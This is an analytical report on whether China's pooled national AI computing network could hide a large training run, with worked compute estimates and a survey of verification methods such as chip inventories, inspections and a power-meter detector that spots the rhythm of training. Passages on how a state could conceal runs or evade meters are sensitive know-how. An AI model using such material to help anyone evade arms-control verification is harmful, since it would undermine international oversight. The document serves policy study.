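No concealed training run has been documented, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. WireScreen and CSET searched public notices for chip purchases and military AI projects, not for unexplained training jobs. If a ministry quietly asked to use 10,000 of a state carrier's chips for two months, there might be no tender, and satellite images wouldn't distinguish that run from ordinary use.

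The absence of public evidence counts for less against a training run on rented machines than against a huge secret site. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that a run on rented machines has taken place, and thinks a real one would have had a 10% chance of leaving a public trace. Finding no trace should lower the estimate only to about 18%. For a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the chance of a public trace might be 80%, and finding none would lower the same 20% estimate to about 5%.

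Outsiders can also be unaware of a run that nobody tried to hide. Companies often announce a model only when it is finished, to keep their plans from competitors. Outsiders know the details of LongCat-2.0 and the nine-cluster run mainly because the developers published them. It would be more suspicious if an organisation with no known source of computing produced a capable model, or if a carrier's large cluster stayed busy for months and its own sales staff could not name a customer.

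## Does pooling make a large training run easier to hide?

Pooling probably makes it a little easier to hide whom a large training run serves. It adds little other secrecy, because foreign observers already can't tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing. The largest runs may even be harder to hide on the national computing network than in a single company's cloud.

### A worked example

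Suppose an organisation trains a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they average 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

100,000 × (0.989 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is about thirty times what Meituan needed for LongCat-2.0 and nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which Rahman (2026) quotes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. This run would exceed the two strictest limits, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, but not the other two, which are both 10^27. A run on 500,000 H100-equivalents would exceed all four.

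The official total that 周 and 赵 reported for the end of September equals 2.62 million H100s. The table compares both runs with that total and with the largest known sites.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Share of China's official total | 4% | 19% |
| Share of the 2030 target | 1% | 5% |
| Compared with VNET's Ulanqab campus | 81% of it | 4 times its size |
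| Compared with Huawei's Horinger campus | 1.2 times its size | 6 times its size |
| Compared with Colossus 2 in Tennessee | 7% of it | 34% of it |
| Power needed at Horinger's efficiency | 210 MW | 1,050 MW |

Epoch AI's site estimates use 8-bit arithmetic and the official total uses 16-bit. This hardly affects the comparison, because the main chips have about the same speed relative to an H100 in both formats.

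The 4% figure understates how conspicuous the run would be. Many of China's AI chips are idle at any moment, and most of the busy ones probably run finished models. If 60% of the capacity is in use and a quarter of that is training, training in China uses about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller run would then equal a quarter of the country's training, and the larger one would need more chips than all current training uses.

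A training run's share of the network may not shrink as the network grows, because leading developers will probably want much larger runs by 2030. TechNode reports a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for that year, of which the smaller run would use 1%. But *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites forecasts that one leading model could need millions of chips by then. Two million H100s would provide about 20% of the target.

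### The size of single sites

A closely synchronised run needs its chips in one place or very near each other, so a customer couldn't spread it across China by taking 4% of every data centre. This weakens the simplest argument that pooling helps, which is that nobody would notice a run using 4% of a huge pool. Of the five Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured and this reference has described, only VNET's could hold the smaller run, and that would leave a fifth of its chips for other users.

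Most places on the network are much too small for a large training run. Guizhou's provincial broadcaster reported in August 2026 that the province had 176 EFLOPS, over 98% of it for AI, and more than 420,000 AI chips. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the smaller run would take 57% of the AI computing in Guizhou, which is one of the eight hubs. China Telecom's campus in Guizhou, its largest AI computing centre in southern China, has just over 20 EFLOPS, a fifth of what that run needs.

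The few sites big enough for a very large training run are also the ones analysts watch most closely. Epoch AI has followed the Horinger campus since builders started clearing the land in October 2023. The first building started up 20 months later. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in an industry model that it sells to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. None of these analysts can see a particular job, but they can give a government a short list of places where a very large one could run.

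China's siting policy makes that list easier to draw up. The eight hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing at the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). Later figures are higher but don't quite match each other:

- Internet Info Agency (2026) quoted Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, as saying that the hubs had nearly 90% at the end of June. He put the national total at 2,400 EFLOPS, while MIIT's figure for the same date was 2,185.
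- DoNews' *我国智算总规模达245万PFLOPS，超八成集中于国家枢纽* (2026) gave a share of over 85% for the end of July, but this includes the three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. The article is also machine-written.

Even at the lowest figure for the hubs' share, all the provinces without a hub have only a fifth of the March total between them, which is 376 EFLOPS, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents. The larger run couldn't fit there, and the smaller one would take more than a quarter of that capacity.

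However, a hub can be very large. The published shares may cover whole hub regions instead of just the ten clusters inside them, and Inner Mongolia alone is bigger than France and Germany combined. The 80% figure is therefore more useful for deciding which regions to search first than for finding a building. Because the concentration comes from the East Data, West Computing programme, it would be the same if nobody had connected the data centres.

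A run could avoid the limit on site size by using several sites at once. Pooling could matter most here in the future, but the largest published Chinese example used about 10,000 chips, and CENI's test used 24. Rahman models such runs and finds that splitting them up reduces efficiency, and that the loss grows with the number of separate copies of the model. Each additional site also involves more staff and possibly another owner. For now, 4% of the national total is a poor guide to how easily a run of this size could go unnoticed.

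### Mixed use

A better argument is that the network's data centres do many kinds of work, so there is an innocent explanation for a large building and its electricity use. Training itself is also ordinary in the hubs. In October 2026, 央视新闻 described Qingyang as a centre for training large models on Chinese-made chips, and said that data from Chongqing travels 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang for the same purpose. A foreign analyst who heard that someone was training a model in Qingyang would therefore have no reason to find it unusual.

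This ambiguity exists with or without the network. Epoch AI says the data centres it tracks worldwide may be used for experiments, training or running finished models. At Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, in one of the hubs, Epoch AI lists Alibaba as the owner of the chips but only as their "likely" user. Alibaba could plausibly explain a busy building there without joining a national pool.

American companies could hide a run of this size even more easily. The smaller run would use only 7% of xAI's Colossus 2. It would use half of Google's Omaha campus, which has 199,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Neither company would need another owner's machines. A run is therefore easier to hide at a very large site with one owner than across a network of smaller sites.

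Sharing a building also makes secrecy harder. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that in data centres where several companies rent space, someone with access to the building could plant a listening device or tamper with the hardware without breaking into a computer system. The article is about Chinese and American companies under the same roof, but foreign agents could try the same thing in China. They would find it much harder to get in, but a ministry worried about spies would still have good reason to prefer a building without other tenants.

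### State orders and silence

The Chinese state can ask a company to give one job priority and can punish people who talk about it. Harithas's CSIS paper makes the strongest published case that this matters. Harithas describes the network as China's most ambitious effort to centralise computing, expects Beijing to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses, and suggests that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one to two years late. The paper is an attempt to think like a Chinese planner and gives no example of a concealed training run.

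China now publishes its total computing capacity about every three months, and the totals are much higher than the network's target of 300 EFLOPS by 2025. This weakens Harithas's suggestion that the target could be a "calculated feint", meant to look unthreatening. The low target also didn't stop outsiders from finding the projects. Strider and SCSP identified more than 750 EFLOPS of planned capacity in 2025, when the official goal for AI computing was 105 EFLOPS. The two figures may use different number formats, so the true gap could be smaller.

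The network also doesn't yet have a central dispatcher that could give a secret job priority everywhere. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily in June 2026 that it was still an open question whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority. Owners also have to work out how to share the benefits. Until they do, an official who wants 100,000 H100-equivalents still has to go to the companies that own them.

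An order is harder to keep secret when it goes to many companies. Tao describes an instruction that data centres with state support must use only Chinese chips. It was issued privately, but foreign reporters found out. The comparison is imperfect, because an instruction about chip purchases affects many people and isn't a state secret, but it suggests that a quiet request to one carrier would be less likely to leak than a request to ten owners.

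Pooling would also expose the job to more people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that running a data centre involves AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. The network adds platform staff, who handle registrations, job files and bills. Most of these people could reveal little, since a technician sees only that the hall is busy and a clerk sees only a customer's name. The researchers would know far more, but the run would need them wherever it took place.

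Other customers might notice too, because fast chips are scarce. The smaller run would take 216 million H100-hours, more than thirteen times what the carriers' trial networks had supplied by about the end of 2025. Those hours would cost about 3.6 billion yuan (roughly $500 million) at November's Beijing rents, more than China Mobile earns from AI computing services in a typical quarter. A large buyer would probably pay less, but someone would still have to pay a very large sum or give up the income.

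Customers who lost their machines would look for others, and some might complain to reporters. Foreign analysts would struggle to tell whether a secret run was the cause, since rents rose by almost half between June and November 2026 without any known secret run. A run on 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably displace too few customers for anyone to notice.

### Monitoring data

The national monitoring platform lets Chinese officials see how busy much of the country's AI computing is, which might help them find free machines for a job they want to hide. Foreign observers can't see this data, but they have lost no information, because they had no such data before the platform existed.

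The platform also gives foreign spies a new target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes cyber operations and communications surveillance among the ways to detect AI computing. A foreign agency would otherwise have to break into many companies to learn how busy their chips were, but one break-in at the platform might be enough to show that a large block of chips had been almost fully busy for three months. How well China protects the platform isn't public, so it's hard to say whether pooling does more to hide a large training run or to expose it.

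### Three places for the same run

To make the effect of pooling easier to see, the table compares the same 100,000 H100-equivalent run on the national network, in one company's cloud and at a dedicated secret site.

| | National network | One company's cloud | Secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Mostly known | Mostly known | Undeclared |
| Room for the run today | Probably only across several sites | At a few companies at most | Only if the state builds it |
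| Who handles it | Several owners and platform staff | One company | Builders, suppliers and operators |
| Records | At several organisations | Mostly inside the company | Construction, power and chip deliveries |
| What a satellite could show | Busy data centres | Busy data centres | Possibly an unexplained building |

A company's cloud offers almost everything the network does and involves fewer people. The company already controls the chips, the software and the staff, and it can train a model without registering the job anywhere. The main difficulty is size, since the run would need almost 90% of China Mobile's AI computing, which is spread over many sites. ByteDance is a more plausible host, because it probably uses more data-centre space than any other Chinese company and already trains large models.

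Chinese companies also use cloud computing abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, a third of the smaller run's total. American law allows such deals.

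Foreign cloud operators keep records, and Washington has influence over many of them, but ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't know how China uses these clouds unless the operators have to identify their customers. A Chinese customer might therefore hide the purpose of a training run in Malaysia about as well as in Gansu, without using the national network.

Of the three, only a secret site could hide both the chips and their location. Sources disagree about how feasible this is. Rahman writes that data centres large enough for leading models can't be hidden because they use too much power and space. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal but don't rule it out. Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that suppliers' documents could expose a hidden site, but that inspections and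 similar methods would struggle against strong security. It seems right not to rule out a hidden site in China, since nobody has tested these methods against a state that was trying hard to hide one.

Missing chips probably wouldn't reveal the site. The site would need about 11% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, or 15% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Both shares are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

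Construction is a bigger risk to secrecy than renting, because a building has to stay secret for years and a rented run for only 90 days. Tom's Hardware, summarising Bloomberg, reports that a state-owned project in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, was meant to hold about 80,500 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which American rules barred China from buying. The site wasn't secret, since local authorities had approved it, but its owner had an obvious reason to be discreet, and reporters still learned the planned number of chips in advance.

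Compared with a company's cloud, the network mainly adds access. An organisation without its own cluster can find machines that belong to strangers, and a reseller may stand between it and their owner, but more companies then hold records of the job. That could be worthwhile for a run on 10,000 chips, but for one on 100,000 H100-equivalents, relying on a single large company would probably be easier and more discreet.

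### Claims about particular sites

Some writers have speculated about specific places where China might hide a large AI project. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster discusses a military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was writing in a personal capacity. He argues that the complex has plenty of space and that its official purpose would explain heavy security.

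Webster also says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and describes his check as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a secret programme would try to hide the evidence, which is true but applies equally to any large military base in China. His article therefore justifies looking at the site, but offers almost no evidence that it contains a data centre.

Harithas similarly suggests in the CSIS paper that aluminium smelters or industrial parks near large dams could provide cover, but presents no evidence that any do. Neither idea depends on the national network. Webster argues that a secret project would want one massive campus, because training across distant sites is less efficient. If he is right, pooling scattered data centres would do little to help such a project.

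### What pooling changes for each kind of secret

Pooling doesn't help China hide how much AI computing it has, and probably makes hiding it slightly harder. Officials need to count machines to schedule them, and they publish the totals. The Star notes that the United States has no equivalent national figure, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it in different ways. China could leave a military site out of its total with or without a network.

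Pooling also doesn't hide where the capacity is. A data centre stays in the same place when it joins the network, and companies that want customers have to advertise. The siting policy has also put most of the country's AI computing in regions that the government has named publicly. A secret site could still exist elsewhere, but the network wouldn't make it harder to find.

Whether pooling hides the existence of a large run depends on the run's size. A run using around 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up 0.4% of the official total and could fit into one of dozens of sites. Foreign observers would probably miss it, but they would probably also miss it in an ordinary company's cloud. At 100,000, only a few sites are large enough, and using several would add cost and mean more people knew about the run. A run using 500,000 would need more computing power than the five measured Chinese sites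 have combined, and so many customers would lose access to their machines that the run would be very hard to keep secret. Reliable cross-site training at these sizes would change this assessment more than any other development.

Pooling helps most to hide a run's customer or purpose. A military institute or ministry could rent machines through a platform or reseller instead of owning a large cluster that would attract attention. Even if foreign analysts knew that a site was training a model, they might see only the name of a cloud company. But for this purpose pooling has only a small advantage over renting directly from a large cloud company, and Beijing may be able to identify the customer. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* sketches one future in which a very capable Chinese model stays inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours. That secrecy would depend on discipline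 among the people who built and used the model, wherever they had trained it.

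## What would agreed monitoring add?

If China agreed to monitoring, other governments could learn whether a large training run is under way in a known data centre, which satellite images can't show. China would have to let foreign inspectors count chips, install instruments and check samples of the computing work. Hidden sites would remain a problem, because inspectors can only monitor buildings they know about. The United States and China set up an AI dialogue in 2026, but they have announced none of these measures.

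### What China would have to permit

| Measure | What China would have to allow | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chip inventory | A list of AI chips, with owners and sites, that foreign inspectors can read | How much capacity exists and where, if the list is honest |
| Site inspections | Visits to count chips, with cameras between visits | False entries in the list, and chips that leave a site |
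| Power meters | Instruments on the electricity supply that the operator can't alter | Whether a large run is under way |
| Workload checks | Logs of each job, and permission to re-run some of them | Whether a large run is under way, and perhaps what the model is for |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, explains how the first two would work together. Each country reports which sites hold AI chips, counts the chips and keeps a register of their owners. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. None of this needs new technology, so the main obstacle is political.

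Inspectors can detect a large number of missing chips by checking a small sample of those a site has declared. If a tenth of the chips on the site's list are missing, an inspector who looks for 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance is about 40%. But a government that wanted to hide a training run would have more reason to leave chips off the list than to invent them, and a sample drawn from the list can't reveal those. Inspectors would therefore also need the right to visit places that China hadn't declared.

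Such a right already exists under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members, including China, must accept short-notice inspections at any facility if another member demands one. No member has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), so nobody knows how well such inspections would work against a major power.

Workload checks would reveal more about a company's business. The operator would log what its chips did, and inspectors would re-run some of the jobs to see whether the results match. They would then add up the chip-hours these jobs used and work out whether enough hours remain for a forbidden run.

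The unexplained share has to be very small. Five percent of China's official capacity is 131,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 100,000 in the 90-day example run. The unexplained hours would be scattered over many sites, making them harder to use for one model. But even at a single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of the capacity over 90 days could perform about as many operations as the whole nine-cluster run.

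Re-running jobs also means showing someone the code and data. Neither government would want its code and data on the other's machines, so they would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart think building one might take years of joint work.

They consider limits on data links more promising, because inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. A site could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that goes in and out of a finished model, but not the much larger exchanges that efficient large-scale training needs. China could accept this only at sites set aside for inference, since many of its data centres openly train models.

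None of these measures directly shows who ordered a model. The code and training data might show that a model was meant for designing weapons rather than helping shoppers, but contracts and interviews would reveal more about the customer. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. In China, an engineer with something to reveal could then have to speak in front of an official, and few engineers would do so freely.

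### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would build a monitoring system around chips, and treat the search for secret data centres as a useful extra. They give three main reasons:

1. A training run may not need a large building. If developers can combine distant clusters, inspectors have to worry about small sites too.
2. Most data centres have nothing to do with AI. When the study came out, other work used over 80% of data centres' power, and some of the buildings ran secret government networks that no country would want to open to inspectors.
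3. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The first reason depends on Scher and Thiergart's judgement that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips. With H100s, such a cluster needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and many ordinary data centres use more. Twenty of these clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They suppose that splitting a training run across the clusters might cost 30% more than using one site, which a government could easily afford.

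The 5,000-chip figure is an informed guess, since nobody has tested it by hiding a cluster and asking analysts to find it. It fits the 10 MW threshold for recognising data centres in satellite images, but at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, 5,000 H100-equivalents would need slightly more, about 10.5 MW.

The assumption about combining clusters is less certain. The nine-cluster run averaged about 1,100 chips per cluster, so 5,000 per site is more than enough. But nobody in China has published a run on close to 100,000 chips across twenty sites. If such runs prove impractical, inspectors could focus on much larger buildings. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

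Any size limit would also have to fall over time. The study cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of the same ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years. The research behind these savings is even harder to monitor. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques in two leading models came from work on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and he knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small.

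In China, tracking new chips would be easier than counting existing ones. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make Huawei's processors, if Beijing let them in, but they would also need to find the chips already in the country. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to count. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling exceeds its best estimate by enough computing power for 188 clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents each.

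Chips could eventually report their own location by timing signals to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart think this is at least two years away, because current chips probably aren't secure enough against a government that possesses them.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, starts from a different question. Scher and Thiergart first ask where the chips are. Baker and colleagues mainly ask which models, data and code a country used, and whether its declarations leave anything out. They propose six sources of evidence, so that a failure in one wouldn't ruin the whole system:

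| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep records of what each chip did | Needs chips that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job | May need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Measure power use and compare it with the declared work | Needs more research and a trusted place to re-run jobs |
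| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for contradictions | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the results |

The two studies have different starting points but focus on computing at a similar scale. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips for several months, and Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of 5,000 chips. Both groups also want inspectors to confirm declared work and look for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public records only as supplements to the six layers.

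They also warn that a government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner and are the most likely to reveal who a customer is or what the computing is for. These layers would face particular problems in China, where the National Intelligence Law obliges people to keep intelligence work secret. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and points to an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower, such as an engineer in Gansu, would still have to reach a foreign official without being caught.

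### Detecting the rhythm of training

Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could identify training from power use if a capable state was trying to fool them. Newer results are more encouraging, though they come from simulations. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examine whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could reveal a large training run when the centre has declared that it runs finished models. The inspector owns the meter, which could clamp onto an input cable, so the inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's figures. Mauricio Baker also worked on the six-layer scheme.

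The method works because training makes power use rise and fall at regular intervals. In each step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In the simulations, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. Power use also varies during inference, but without a regular cycle, because requests arrive irregularly.

The pace of training changes too, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating processor or a congested link can slow the whole run for hours. The detector therefore has to follow a beat that moves:

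1. The meter records power use for five minutes.
2. Software cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Each frequency in each frame gets a score, L, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. The software looks for the path through the frames with the highest total score. It subtracts one point for every 0.0625 cycles per second that the path jumps from one frame to the next.

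The result for the whole recording is:

V = (sum of L along the best path − points lost to jumps) ÷ 36

If V is above a set threshold, the software reports training. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and astronomers have used it to search for gravitational waves.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on 200 simulated recordings with a large training run and 200 without, at each of several rates of drift. In both groups, eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs (fine-tuning adapts an existing model) shared a tenth of the peak power. The threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large run. The detector found every large run whose pace was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those that drifted most. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those that drifted moderately.

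A simple meter is enough if it takes two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. To monitor for longer, Kimpson and colleagues combine the scores from successive periods. They compare each score with those of 5,000 simulated periods without a large run, and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They convert p to a value e = 1 ÷ (2√p), multiply these values together as the day goes on, and raise an alarm only if the product exceeds 1,000.

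A period that beats all 5,000 has an e of about 35, so two in a row push the product past 1,000 and set off the alarm. A typical period has an e of about 0.7, which makes the product smaller. Without a large training run, e averages about 1, so the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector watches. Three of 2,000 simulated days without a large run produced false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with that limit. If inspectors put one meter on each of the fifty or so Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips, they would have about a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm. The calculation assumes that a false alarm in one period doesn't make one in the next more likely, which may not hold at a real site.

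When the simulated operator tried to avoid detection, hiding remained possible in some cases, at a large cost in extra computing.

The biggest weakness is the data. The training simulations use published measurements from data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference simulations themselves and haven't compared them with real recordings. They plan a test on real hardware with many chips. They cite an experiment that distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but it used a probe on a GPU's own power cables, and inspectors are unlikely to get that close.

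The meter also detects training only by its rhythm, and some ordinary work, such as running a finished model over a huge batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm. An alarm would therefore be a reason to inspect a site, but it would not prove a violation.

Companies in China train models openly in the computing hubs, so a meter at a hub would often detect the rhythm of training, but it couldn't show on its own whose run it was or how large. The method would be much more useful at sites China had declared inference-only. Where several companies share a building, inspectors would probably want a meter for each hall.

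### China's own platform as a starting point

China already collects much of the information a chip inventory would need. If other places keep chip-by-chip records like Xiamen's, Beijing could produce a first list of sites and chips fairly quickly. The list could include small sites, since Shanghai's registration threshold is far below the 6 MW that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs.

Inspectors could then compare the platform's records with their own measurements. If the platform showed that a hall was mostly idle while an outside meter showed it near full power, they would know to inspect that hall next.

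Foreign inspectors couldn't rely on the platform alone, because the Chinese government runs it and, as the party under inspection, would choose what to share. The platform's records are incomplete even for Beijing. In July 2026 the officials' count included about a million H100-equivalents of computing that the platform didn't monitor, ten times what the smaller example run would use. Private clusters and resellers' customers may be missing too. These gaps probably have innocent causes, but they would make a deliberate omission harder to recognise.

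China would have reasons to refuse monitoring even if it had no secret training run. The records contain details of companies' customers and contracts, and a full inventory would show Washington who owns smuggled Nvidia chips. China might therefore make an honest declaration only if the United States promised not to punish those owners.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks go back to President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

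When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

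On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

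Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xinhua). Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence" but opposed global rules that could constrain it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Xinhua account doesn't mention that agreement.

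As publicly described, neither the dialogue nor the incident channel includes monitoring how computing is used, and the Shenzhen talks didn't add it. The published statements mention no chip inventories, inspections or meters. The incident channel depends on a government choosing to report a problem, so it wouldn't reveal a training run that China wanted to keep secret. Sharing ways to test models could help inspectors later, but the tests are for models that a developer is ready to release, not for checking what a data centre is computing.

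Chip exports could give China a reason to accept more monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported chips, it might not need such broad export bans. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so Beijing might allow meters at sites that use American chips. For now, Washington is adding restrictions instead, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to better relations. Such a deal would also leave out Chinese-made chips, which supply about half of the AI computing inside China by ChinaTalk's count.
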